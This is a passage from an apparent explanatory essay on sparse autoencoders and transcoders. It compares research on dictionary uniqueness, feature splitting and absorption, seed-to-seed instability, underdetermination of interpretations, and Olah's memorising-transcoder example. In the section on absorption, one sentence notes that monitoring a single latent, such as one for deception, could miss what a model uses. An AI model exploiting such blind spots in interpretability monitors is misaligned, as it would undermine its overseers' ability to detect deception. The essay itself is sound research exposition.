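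- **Well-separated directions.** No combination of 2*K* or fewer directions comes close to cancelling out. This is a stricter form of the uniqueness condition that Ben's dictionary failed for two objects.
- **Rich inputs.** For any choice of *K* atoms, there are inputs that use only those atoms, at strengths varied enough that no finite number of smaller subspaces contains them all. If *K* is 2, for example, the strengths cannot all lie on a few lines in the plane.

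Suppose another dictionary with well-separated directions also reproduces every activation exactly. Peng and colleagues prove that some input must need at least *K* of its latents to be active. If the dictionary has fewer than *M* latents, some input must need at least 2*K*. If it has *M* latents and uses at most *K* at once, it is the same list in a different order. The theorem does not rule out longer dictionaries that use *K* or more latents at once.

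Ben's nine-latent dictionary used one latent at a time where Ada's used two. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes rich inputs. Their objects always had one colour and one shape, each at strength 1, so the inputs were far from rich. Natural language may also violate this assumption. For example, a word cannot begin with both S and T, so if "begins with S" and "begins with T" were both atoms, no input could combine them.

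Peng and colleagues say that the theorem does not show that atoms exist, and that its conclusion is so strong that one might take it as evidence against its assumptions. The theorem also concerns exact dictionaries, whereas a trained SAE leaves some error and may have far fewer latents than there are atoms.

A second theorem, the recovery principle, covers dictionaries that are too small. It applies when no atom always accompanies another, the atoms' strengths vary enough, and the dictionary has the right limit on active latents and an error within a constant factor of the best possible for its size. Under these conditions, a dictionary with *m* latents contains a close match for every atom whose frequency exceeds a constant multiple of the total frequency of all atoms outside the *m* most common.

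This guarantee is rather weak. If the frequency of the *i*-th most common atom is proportional to 1/*i*², the number of atoms certain to appear grows only with the square root of *m*. For 10,000 latents, that is roughly a hundred atoms, up to an unknown constant factor. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share in simulations than is guaranteed. But *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports that none of 200 SAEs fitted to data with a known dictionary recovered the whole dictionary, despite near-perfect reconstruction.

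### Three predictions

Peng and colleagues draw three predictions from their theory. Many latents in a small SAE should have matches in every larger one. SAEs trained on different data should share the atoms that are common in both datasets. Large enough SAEs should have latents for both broad categories and their subcategories. This last prediction rests on a further theorem about atoms that occur only when a broader atom does.

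Peng and colleagues tested the predictions on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, which people use to search for similar texts. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on the embeddings of 90 million texts. These embeddings differ from the layer-by-layer activations of a model that writes text, which they name as a natural next step.

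In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of directions for the Gemini model and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger SAEs. Peng and colleagues used a similarity threshold of 0.7, as Leask and colleagues did. When they compared how strongly latents activated on the same texts, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%. More common latents were more likely to have matches, as the theory implies.

To test the second prediction, they trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text, including one from datasets built on Wikipedia and another from datasets that were not. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched across pairs of collections. With principal component analysis, the figure was never above 15% and was usually close to zero.

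These results are compatible with those of Leask and colleagues, who asked how much of a larger dictionary is missing from a small one, whereas Peng and colleagues asked how much of a small dictionary reappears in larger ones. Seventy per cent of 4,096 latents is about 2,900, which would make up only about 2% of a dictionary with 131,072. Most of the small dictionary can therefore reappear in the large one even when most of the large one is new. Peng and colleagues expect small dictionaries to be incomplete, because the rarer atoms don't fit.

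The 30% of latents that don't have a match at every size are harder to interpret. Peng and colleagues think that small SAEs often contain "molecules", directions that mix several atoms. One latent in a Gemini SAE with 4,096 latents activates on mathematical transforms and also on a question about Autobots, the robots in the *Transformers* films. Its direction is roughly a sum of directions in the largest SAE, which has separate latents for the word "transform", the *Transformers* franchise and electrical transformers, among others.

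Leask and colleagues decomposed latents of a large SAE into something like the latents of a small one, whereas Peng and colleagues decomposed latents of a small SAE into those of a large one. Both are arithmetically possible, because if one direction is the sum of two others, any of the three can be written in terms of the other two, with minus signs if necessary. Peng and colleagues treat the latents of their largest SAE as stand-ins for atoms, but the decomposition does not show that these latents are atoms.

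They can therefore agree that "Einstein" is not atomic in the GPT-2 dictionary, where they would call it a molecule. They expect such mixtures to separate in larger dictionaries with enough active latents. They found some evidence of this among latents for words that begin with particular letters, such as "ap" and "ad". The median similarity between these latents' directions was 0.144 in the Gemini SAE with 32,768 latents and 0.008 in the one with 131,072, where the directions were almost perpendicular.

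*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reports the opposite trend for standard SAEs, whose directions shared more structure as the dictionaries grew. A meta-SAE trained on Peng and colleagues' dictionaries could help settle the matter. On their theory, it should eventually explain less of the variance as the dictionaries grow. If it explained more, the mixtures would not be separating.

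### Do broad latents return?

The usual view is that broad latents disappear as dictionaries grow. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, and says that this splitting often continues in larger dictionaries. *Tree SAE* (2026) also says that enlarging an SAE makes splitting worse.

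Peng and colleagues predict that the broad latents will return. They imagine a model with atoms for pets, dogs and cats. If the dictionary has room for only one latent in this family, the best choice is mostly "pet", with a little "dog" and "cat" mixed in. If there is room for two, the best choices are "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no latent activates on pets in general. If there is room for three, the dictionary can have a latent for each atom, so the "pet" latent returns.

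They found a case like this among words that begin with "a". For each two-letter beginning, the table gives the share of words that activated the broad "a" latent in three of their Gemini SAEs.

| Latents in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the SAE with 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" activated on most of those words instead. The largest SAE had both the narrow latents and a broad one that activated on nearly all the words. Peng and colleagues also tested hierarchies of places and biological species. At every level of all three hierarchies, one of the two largest SAEs had the best average match between latents and categories.

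Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, concludes, to the contrary, that splitting continues without end. Suppose a text activates two latents, with strengths *a* and *b*. A new latent that points in the direction of their sum can reproduce it alone, at a strength of no more than *a* + *b*, because the sum of two vectors is never longer than their combined lengths. If the penalty is on the sum of the strengths, the penalty with the new latent is no larger, and it is smaller if the two directions differ. With unlimited latents, the best dictionary can therefore have one for every data point, although data points that lie in the same direction from the dictionary's constant term can share one.

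Dorrell also proves that, with this penalty, an optimal dictionary never has a latent that is on only when another is on, so "Labrador" and "dog" cannot both be latents if "Labrador" always comes with "dog". Dorrell found no pair that broke this rule among 3,700 latents of a GPT-2 SAE, using the kind of text the SAE was trained on. By contrast, Peng and colleagues count 114,762 pairs of broad and narrow latents in their largest Gemini SAE, including "food" and "potatoes".

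The two theories reach different conclusions under different conditions. Peng and colleagues use TopK SAEs, which have no sparsity penalty, so replacing two latents with one gains nothing if there is room for both. Their theorem is about dictionaries with fewer latents than there are atoms, while Dorrell's limit may require a latent for almost every data point. Peng and colleagues' largest SAE had only one latent for about every 700 training texts. Both theories could be right, because broad latents could return at one dictionary size and split again at a much larger one.

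"Splitting continues" and "broad latents return" therefore contradict each other only if they are about the same training method and the same range of sizes. Once researchers specify these, they can test the claims. They could train SAEs with 131,072 latents on the same embeddings, some with a penalty on the strengths and some with a fixed number of active latents. If broad latents returned only with the fixed number, the penalty would be the likely reason for the difference. If broad latents did not return with either method in SAEs trained on a language model's activations, that would be evidence against Peng and colleagues' theory for those activations.

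Splitting doesn't show that the network has finer distinctions. Shi and colleagues tested dictionaries on artificial data from only two sources, which were round clouds of points in 100 dimensions that didn't overlap. A dictionary of 1,000 random latents had a lower sum of error and penalty than the best dictionary of two latents.

### Silent latents and the number switched on

Because of absorption, a latent for words beginning with S might not activate on "short". One person might call the latent faulty. Another might say that it works perfectly and should be labeled "begins with S, but isn't the word 'short'". If they agree about which words activate it, they disagree only about the label.

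Chanin and colleagues investigated the factual question of where the network holds the information that "short" begins with S. They asked Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of a word and measured the score it gave the correct letter, minus the average score of the other letters. Switching off the latent for "short" reduced this difference by more than 6, while switching off any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. After they removed the part of that latent's direction that indicates an initial S, switching off what remained had no significant effect.

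So Gemma does use the S direction for "short", but the dictionary includes that direction in another latent. Anyone who monitored only the S latent would miss that the model was using the information, and the same could happen with a latent for deception.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested. Its rate rose with dictionary size and fell as more latents were on at once. In Gemma 2 2B, the average rate reached about 35%, although that figure depends on thresholds they set by hand and covers only the spelling task. They concluded that changing the size or sparsity of an SAE would not be enough to solve the problem.

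Peng and colleagues are more hopeful, partly because they make a different assumption about strengths. Suppose "short" gives the activation *su* + *tv*, where *s* and *t* can vary. A dictionary with the directions *u* and *u* + *v* can reproduce it with strengths *s* − *t* and *t*. (Rescaling the directions to length one doesn't change the argument.) If *s* and *t* are always equal, the first latent is always off, so the dictionary needs one active latent instead of two. If *s* is larger, both latents are on and the dictionary saves nothing. If *t* is larger, the first strength would have to be negative, which an SAE doesn't allow, so the reconstruction has some error.

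Complete absorption without error therefore requires the two strengths to keep a fixed ratio. In Chanin and colleagues' toy model, both were always 1. Peng and colleagues allow the narrower atom to be the stronger one. The more realistic assumption may vary from case to case, but one can identify it by measuring how the two strengths vary across many sentences that contain "short".

The other possible remedy is to let more latents be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that the number of active latents has a correct value and that most SAEs set it too low. They built a toy model with five perpendicular directions, with an average of two active at a time. The first direction tended to occur with each of the others. An SAE that allowed an average of two active latents recovered all five directions. They started another SAE at the correct solution but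 allowed an average of only 1.8 active latents, and training moved it away from that solution. The latents for the other four directions each picked up some of the first direction.

This mixing lowers the reconstruction error because an SAE with too few active latents cannot represent every active direction. If two directions often occur together, adding a little of one to the other's latent recovers part of what is missing. If they rarely occur together, subtracting a little can also help, so a latent for French poetry might include a small negative component of the Harry Potter direction. In a larger toy model with 50 directions, about 11 were active at once. With a limit of five active latents, an SAE with the correct directions had an error of 4.88, while a trained SAE with badly mixed directions had an error of 2.73, so a researcher who compared them by reconstruction error would choose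 the wrong one.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the best number of latents to have on at once is around 200 for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The publicly available SAEs they examined very commonly had fewer than 100. Their estimate is based on how similar a dictionary's directions are to one another, and it agrees with tests of how well a few latents can classify text. They warn that the similarity measure is better at ruling out numbers that are far too low than at finding the exact optimum. One number may not suit every latent, since with 750 on at once in one layer of Gemma, some latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed.

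Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs had between 35 and 44 latents active at a time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not study GPT-2, so we don't know whether this was too few. If it was, some of the composition found with the meta-SAE could come from the sparsity setting rather than the dictionary's size.

Peng and colleagues' evidence raises the same issue. They allowed 32 active latents in their smaller SAEs and 128 in the two largest, so the dictionaries in which the broad latent for "a" returned differed from the smaller ones in both size and number of active latents. When they allowed the smaller SAEs 128 as well, the broad latent no longer disappeared at intermediate sizes. They suggest that splitting may happen mainly because the limit on active latents is too tight. This weakens the table as evidence that size alone brings broad latents back.

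Everyone in this dispute can agree that too tight a limit makes the problems worse, but they differ over whether absorption would remain with the right limit. To find out, one could train SAEs of several sizes on the layer of Gemma where Chanin and colleagues found the S latent, with 50, 100, 200 and 400 latents active at each size. Peng and colleagues' theory suggests that in a large enough SAE with a suitable limit, some latent will activate on nearly all words beginning with S, including "short", while Chanin and colleagues' results suggest that gaps in its activation will remain.

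## Dictionaries that fit equally well but share few latents

An SAE's latents depend on its random seed as well as on deliberate choices such as dictionary size. The seed is the number that determines the SAE's directions before training begins. Two researchers can train SAEs of the same size and sparsity on the same model and text, and still end up with very different dictionaries because they used different seeds.

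### Two runs of the same training

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much the features differ between SAEs. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They used the same eight billion words in the same order for every SAE.

Latents come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose matched them across dictionaries with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder rows and once on the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared only if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. By this criterion, two dictionaries shared 42% of their latents. Taking each latent's nearest neighbour in the other dictionary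 gave almost the same figure.

Some of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given only this label could tell with 86.5% accuracy which passages activated the latent. The latent paired with it in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 and activated on fragments of longer words, often in languages other than English.

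When Paulo and Belrose trained dictionaries with nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in one dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. Overlap was lower in larger dictionaries and in those with more latents active at once, and higher after longer training. It was only 30% for dictionaries of about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3.1 8B. SAEs trained with a penalty on the sum of activation strengths overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of smaller dictionaries of that penalised type had found that over 90% of latents recurred.

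### How much depends on the measurement

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, are more optimistic. They also pair latents one to one, but report the average similarity of the pairs. If $d_i$ and $d'_j$ are the decoder directions of two dictionaries, all of length one, their score is

$$\frac{1}{M}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left|\langle d_i,\, d'_{\pi(i)}\rangle\right|$$

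where π ranges over all one-to-one pairings. TopK SAEs for Pythia 160M scored about 0.80.

The same pair of dictionaries could have an average similarity of 0.80 and a shared fraction of 42%. Someone who called SAEs "consistent" because of the average and someone who called them "inconsistent" because of the fraction might disagree only about what "consistent" means. But the dictionaries in the two studies also differ. Paulo and Belrose's average similarity was 0.72 for latents that got the same partner in both pairings and 0.33 for the rest, so their overall average must be below 0.80. Song and colleagues used dictionaries half the size, took activations from a different place in the model, and chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement.

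Studies conflict more directly about architecture. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs depend more on the seed than SAEs with a penalty on the strengths, while Song and colleagues found the reverse. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, note this conflict and report a suggested explanation, that the SAEs had different numbers of dead latents. Dead latents never activate, so training may leave them close to their random starting directions, and a dictionary with many of them will look unstable if they are counted. The claim that TopK is more stable is therefore not definite until both sides say which latents they are counting.

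Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at once. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in no more than 5%. For SAEs with a penalty on the latents' strengths and about as many active latents, the figures were 81% and 0.3%. This supports Paulo and Belrose, at least for GPT-2. But the more repeatable SAEs explained only 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK.

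The share of TopK latents that almost never reappeared levelled off at about 8% after ten billion words of training.

### Runs that start in the same place

In 2025, Thomas Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal SAEs to make dictionaries more repeatable. In these SAEs, each decoder direction has to stay close to a weighted average of fixed reference points, usually the centres of clusters of activations. Brzozowski and Chung noticed that every run started with its decoder directions at the same cluster centres, so the dictionaries were identical before training and might have agreed afterwards only because they had not moved far.

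To test this, Brzozowski and Chung started ordinary TopK SAEs from the cluster centres too. The table gives the distance between two trained dictionaries, which is one minus the average cosine similarity under the best pairing of their latents.

| SAE | Image model | Pythia 160M |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

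The ordinary SAEs with a shared start agreed best, so the archetypal constraint does not explain why the dictionaries were similar. In a separate experiment on Pythia, Brzozowski and Chung gave archetypal SAEs different random starts. The distance between runs fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million words, while for ordinary SAEs it fell to 0.17. They tested only one layer of one language model and one class of images, and did not search for better settings.

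They distinguish stability, which means that two finished dictionaries agree, from stabilization, which means that runs with different starting points converge. Two researchers who both call their SAEs "stable" may therefore mean different things. Only convergence is evidence that the activations favour a particular dictionary. Their *Aligned Training* (2026) reports better agreement between seeds on Gemma 2 2B, using a method that fixes the inner product of each latent's encoder row and decoder direction at one.

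One can also select repeatable latents after training. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from many runs, kept the ones most likely to reappear, and briefly trained a new SAE initialized with them. The new SAE explained nearly as much of the variance as an ordinary one.

### Dictionaries with random parts

If standard scores could identify the directions a network uses, a dictionary of random directions should score badly. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested this on activations from Gemma 2 2B in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They froze the decoder directions at random values in some SAEs and the encoder rows in others. In a third group, which they call soft-frozen, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction.

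The soft-frozen SAEs did almost as well as fully trained ones. With about 160 latents active, a soft-frozen SAE explained 79% of the variance, and a trained one of the same type explained 85%. In another type, labels were 88% accurate at predicting when latents would activate, compared with 90% after full training. Soft-frozen SAEs were also as good at targeted edits, such as changing the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

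"Random" is slightly misleading for these SAEs. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still get 1 − 0.8², or 36%, of its squared length from training. This matters because SAEs with a completely frozen decoder explained only 58% of the variance and were worse at the edits. They did match trained SAEs on one test, classifying texts with a single latent. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any topic.

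Two dictionaries whose decoders are completely frozen at random directions should fit about equally well but share almost no latents. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and two directions drawn uniformly at random in that many dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of around 1/√2304, or 0.02, far below the 0.7 at which latents count as shared.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave the SAEs the correct size and sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions and TopK recovered 43%. The directions they missed were mainly the rare ones. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%. Korznikov and colleagues present their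 results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs.

### What the owners of the two dictionaries disagree about

Suppose Cara has the Pythia dictionary with the Supreme Court latent and Dev has the one without it. Suppose also that the two dictionaries have nearly the same reconstruction error, as one would expect of runs with the same settings. Cara says, "The model has a feature for country names in court citations," and Dev says it doesn't. They agree about the activations, both dictionaries' errors, and how often repeated training produces such a latent.

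Cara and Dev may not disagree. If Cara means that her run produced this latent and Dev means that his did not, both claims are true, because each is about a different fit.

Cara and Dev may instead disagree about what "the model's features" means. Cara might apply the phrase to any latent whose label predicts when it activates, and Dev only to latents that appear in nearly every run. If they describe a disputed latent without using the phrase, Cara says its label predicts when it activates, and Dev says it seldom recurs across runs. Each accepts the other's statement, so the dispute is verbal.

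But Cara might mean that later layers of Pythia respond to this direction when they process court citations, and Dev might deny that. This disagreement is about the network, and they can state it without the word "feature". Reconstruction error cannot settle it because, as in Ada and Ben's network, the activations at one layer do not depend on how later layers use them.

Philosophers call this underdetermination. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), following the philosopher W. V. Quine, describes it as a situation where incompatible explanations are equally consistent with all the available evidence. In a verbal dispute, the two sides already agree about the facts, so clearer wording would help them but more evidence about the network would not. In an underdetermined dispute, the two sides contradict each other even after stating their claims clearly, and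 new evidence may settle the dispute.

In this case, Cara and Dev could remove Cara's direction from the activations on many citations and check whether Pythia's predictions change. If the predictions never change, Dev is probably right. If they do, he might reply that Cara's direction is roughly a sum of several of his own and the network responds to each separately. They could then remove his directions one at a time. Some of these experiments may be inconclusive, but each could rule out a view that reconstruction error leaves open.

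Uniqueness theorems such as Peng and colleagues' require dictionaries to meet certain conditions, and *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that whether SAEs learn such dictionaries is poorly understood. Even a unique best fit would not answer the question about later layers.

People who don't want to take a side could adopt constructive empiricism, which *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* discusses. On this view, one can accept a theory because it predicts observations correctly without believing its claims about things nobody can observe. A constructive empiricist could use Cara's dictionary for prediction and control and leave open whether its latents are the model's real concepts. Paulo and Belrose come close to this view when they call an SAE's latents a "pragmatically useful decomposition". A constructive empiricist still has to check that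 the dictionary predicts well, including under interventions.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

For a very small network, researchers can list every candidate explanation of a certain kind and count how many pass the usual tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

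They first tested every possible circuit by deleting the neurons and connections outside it and checking whether what remained still computed XOR without error. 85 circuits did. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

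They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for groups of neurons that could be carrying it out. They tested whether changing a step of the algorithm had the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change in the neurons. For just two candidate algorithms, they found 159 arrangements with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

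Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. Many of the conflicts they count this way seem to disappear under elimination. For example, "these neurons are enough to compute XOR" and "those neurons are enough to compute XOR" can both be true. They conflict only if each circuit is claimed to be *the* way the network computes XOR.

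The same is true of some of the gates. A neuron might have an activation of 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. If we count everything above 0.3 as a 1, the neuron is an OR gate. If we set the threshold at 0.7, it is an AND gate. Two people who choose different thresholds agree about all three activations. They disagree about the facts only if they also make different claims about how later neurons respond to those activations.

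*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which further experiments can distinguish between explanations that fit equally well. A network has an input X, which is 0 or 1, and two internal units, A and B, which both copy X. The output is 1 if either unit is 1. Someone who sees only inputs and outputs cannot tell whether the network relies on A, on B or on both. Setting X to 0 and forcing B to 1 gives an output of 1, which refutes the view that only A matters. Forcing A to 1 instead refutes the view that only B matters, so the only explanation left is that the network uses both. Before these interventions, the right conclusion to report would have been that either path is sufficient.

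Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation need not be unique if it is good enough for prediction and control. They compare their results to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different entities but make identical predictions. Cara and Dev cannot yet treat their dictionaries as notational variants of this kind, because they haven't done the obvious experiments.

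In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) give a reason to take differences between circuits less seriously. They ran a standard circuit-finding algorithm on five Pythia models that had to copy a sequence of words. They varied only how common the words were, and repeated each search three times. The 75 resulting circuits had different connections, as if the models handled rare and common words differently. But connections found with one group of words also helped with the others, and a core common to most groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Internal states were also interchangeable between groups. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the algorithm was sampling from a set of equivalent circuits for a single computation.

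*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which measures how often claims about circuits change when researchers make different but defensible choices of method, calls this result the strongest objection to its design. The changes might show only which of several equivalent circuits a search happened to find. But equivalence can't always be assumed. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. It found that different sets of neurons were often sufficient for the same answer when the model's confidence in that answer was low, and less often when it was high.

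### Is a latent real only if it recurs?

Dev might propose that a latent is real only if it recurs across seeds. Song and colleagues claim only that a recurring latent is more likely to reflect a stable pattern in the data than an accident of one run. If Dev is defining "real", his proposal can't be tested. If he means that the network uses all the directions that recur and no others, he could be wrong because it doesn't use some of them or because it also uses directions that don't recur.

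Some evidence supports him. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched off randomly chosen latents, those that rarely recurred had much less effect on reconstruction and on the model's next-word predictions, even though the team switched off four times as many of them to make up for their activating less often. When the team trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, labels for the latents could still score well, but very few of the latents recurred. Recurrence therefore reflects something about a trained network that labels can miss.

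But a latent can also recur because of how people train SAEs. The simplest cause is a shared starting point. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection began from the same seed, which may partly explain the similarities between those dictionaries. Even with different seeds, training favors sparse descriptions in every run. Ben's "blue square" latent could recur for that reason, whether or not the next layer used the combination. The choice of text also matters, as Peng and colleagues' comparison of different collections showed.

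Lim and Dasari (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, can predict from a single TopK run which latents will recur. The best single predictor is how crowded a latent's neighbourhood is, with latents in dense regions more likely to recur than isolated ones. This could mean that dense regions contain something important. It could also be partly an effect of the matching rule, since a crowded region offers more candidates that might pass the similarity threshold. (Recurring transcoder latents mostly match single MLP neurons, which is better evidence that they correspond to something in the network.)

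The rule can also fail by excluding directions that are really there. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data made from only 80 directions. The SAEs matched the true directions with an average similarity of 0.95, but matched each other at only 0.77. When there are more latents than true directions, several latents can match the same direction well, and different runs can learn different ones. A low score between runs therefore doesn't show that either dictionary missed the true directions.

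Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 directions in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the directions in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly on every run. Latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although those directions had also generated the data. The runs did have the plane roughly in common. Something similar may happen in GPT-2, where the rarely recurring latents of different runs lie in much the same subspace. But that subspace takes up around 60% of the available dimensions, so having it in common is a much weaker form of agreement than having a plane in common.

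The Supreme Court latent could be a case like this. The tests that switched off latents in GPT-2 measured average effects over ordinary text, and a direction that matters only for legal citations would hardly affect that average. If Cara shows that Pythia gets worse at completing citations when she removes this latent's direction, but not when she removes other directions of similar size from the same activations, she has good evidence that the network uses it, even if no dictionary trained from another seed contains the latent.

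## Sparse autoencoders against transcoders

Cara and Dev trained the same kind of dictionary, but suppose that Eva and Finn train different kinds on one MLP. Eva trains an SAE to reconstruct the MLP's outputs, and Finn trains a transcoder to predict those outputs from the MLP's inputs. Both dictionaries have 16,000 latents and low error, but many of Eva's latents have no counterpart among Finn's. Eva and Finn each say of their own latents, "These are the MLP's features."

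### Contents and computation

With the word barred, Eva says that the MLP's outputs are approximately sums of a few directions from her list. Finn says that one can predict the outputs by scoring the inputs against his encoder rows and adding up the directions of the latents that switch on. Both statements can be true, since Eva makes no claim about how the MLP produces its outputs. Some apparent differences between the lists also arise because Eva's encoder rows apply to the MLP's output and Finn's to its input. Two latents could therefore have the same direction and completely different rows without any conflict.

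Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, calls these two jobs modelling representation and modelling computation. He thinks that researchers, himself included, underestimated how big a change they were making when they adopted transcoders in 2024. An SAE's latents are axes for describing activations. If they are readable and account for the activations, the description is valid, though it may make the model's next steps awkward to follow. A transcoder can have readable latents and low error but reach the right outputs through different steps than the MLP, and it may then fail on inputs unlike its training data.

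Some comparisons of the two tools don't concern either job. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that labels describe transcoder latents more accurately than sparse autoencoder latents, even when the latents are only weakly active. Eva can accept this result without changing her position, because it concerns how easy a latent is to describe.

Eva and Finn do disagree if Eva also claims that the MLP builds its outputs by adding her directions one at a time, because Finn's dictionary implies a different claim about the computation. Shi and colleagues grade claims on a scale from identifying what is present in an activation to explaining the network's computation. Claims near the explanatory end require an intervention and a measured change in behaviour. Finn needs that evidence as much as Eva does, because low error does not show that his transcoder is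 mechanistically faithful.

### A layer that takes absolute values

Olah's example of an unfaithful transcoder is small enough to check by hand. The layer takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Each output is the absolute value of the input in the same position, computed as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so an input of −0.4 gives 0 + 0.4. In the training data, each input is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. Transcoders trained on this data learned almost exactly the right solution, with one latent for the positive values of each input and one for the negative values.

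Olah then added a repeated example, *p* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), which made up 5% of the data in one run. The transcoder learned a dedicated latent that activated on *p* and output *p*. The latents for the first three inputs also rotated, so they no longer activated on *p*. But the layer does not treat *p* specially, so the transcoder had memorised something that the layer had not.

The following latent, with weights chosen for easy arithmetic, does the same thing:

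$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$$

At *p*, the sum is 3, so the strength is 1 and the output is *p*, as in the layer. The right solution needs three active latents at *p*, while memorising needs only one. If *p* is one example in twenty, memorising it saves an average of 0.1 active latents per input. Olah found that memorising latents require both a repeated example and a sparsity penalty, and that the product of the two strengths determines whether they form.

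Now lower the first input to 0.9 and leave the others at 1. The layer returns 0.9, 1 and 1. The memorising latent has a strength of 0.9 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.9, so it returns 0.9 three times (assuming that the other latents stay off this close to *p*). The difference is clearest in the Jacobian, a table of how fast each output changes as each input changes. For the first three inputs and outputs near *p*, the two tables are

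$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad J_{\text{latent}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

In the layer, the first input affects only the first output. In the transcoder, it affects all three.

Suppose Finn says that the layer has a feature for *p* and a colleague denies it. If they avoid the word "feature", Finn claims that the layer handles the first three inputs jointly when they are all close to 1, and his colleague claims that it handles each one separately. No measurement at *p* can decide between them, but a single run at (0.9, 1, 1) refutes Finn's claim.

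An SAE trained on this layer's outputs might also have a latent with the direction *p*. If Eva took it to mean only that the output (1, 1, 1, 0, …) is common, she would be right. Eva and Finn could then both have *p* in their dictionaries and call it a feature of the layer, but their agreement would be verbal, since only Finn would be mistaken.

A memorising latent is not always a fault. Olah expects language models to memorise some of their training data, and a faithful transcoder should have latents for the memorised text. Researchers therefore have to compare the latent's behaviour with the model's on slightly altered text.

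### Matching the Jacobian

As a remedy, Olah proposes training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian as well as its outputs. Comparing weights directly can mislead, because two layers can have different weights and do the same thing. For example, reordering the neurons, or doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and halving its output weights, doesn't change what the layer does. These changes don't affect the Jacobian either. In a ReLU layer, the Jacobian is a sum with one term for each active neuron, and each term combines that neuron's input and output weights.

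Jacobian matching adds a penalty to the loss:

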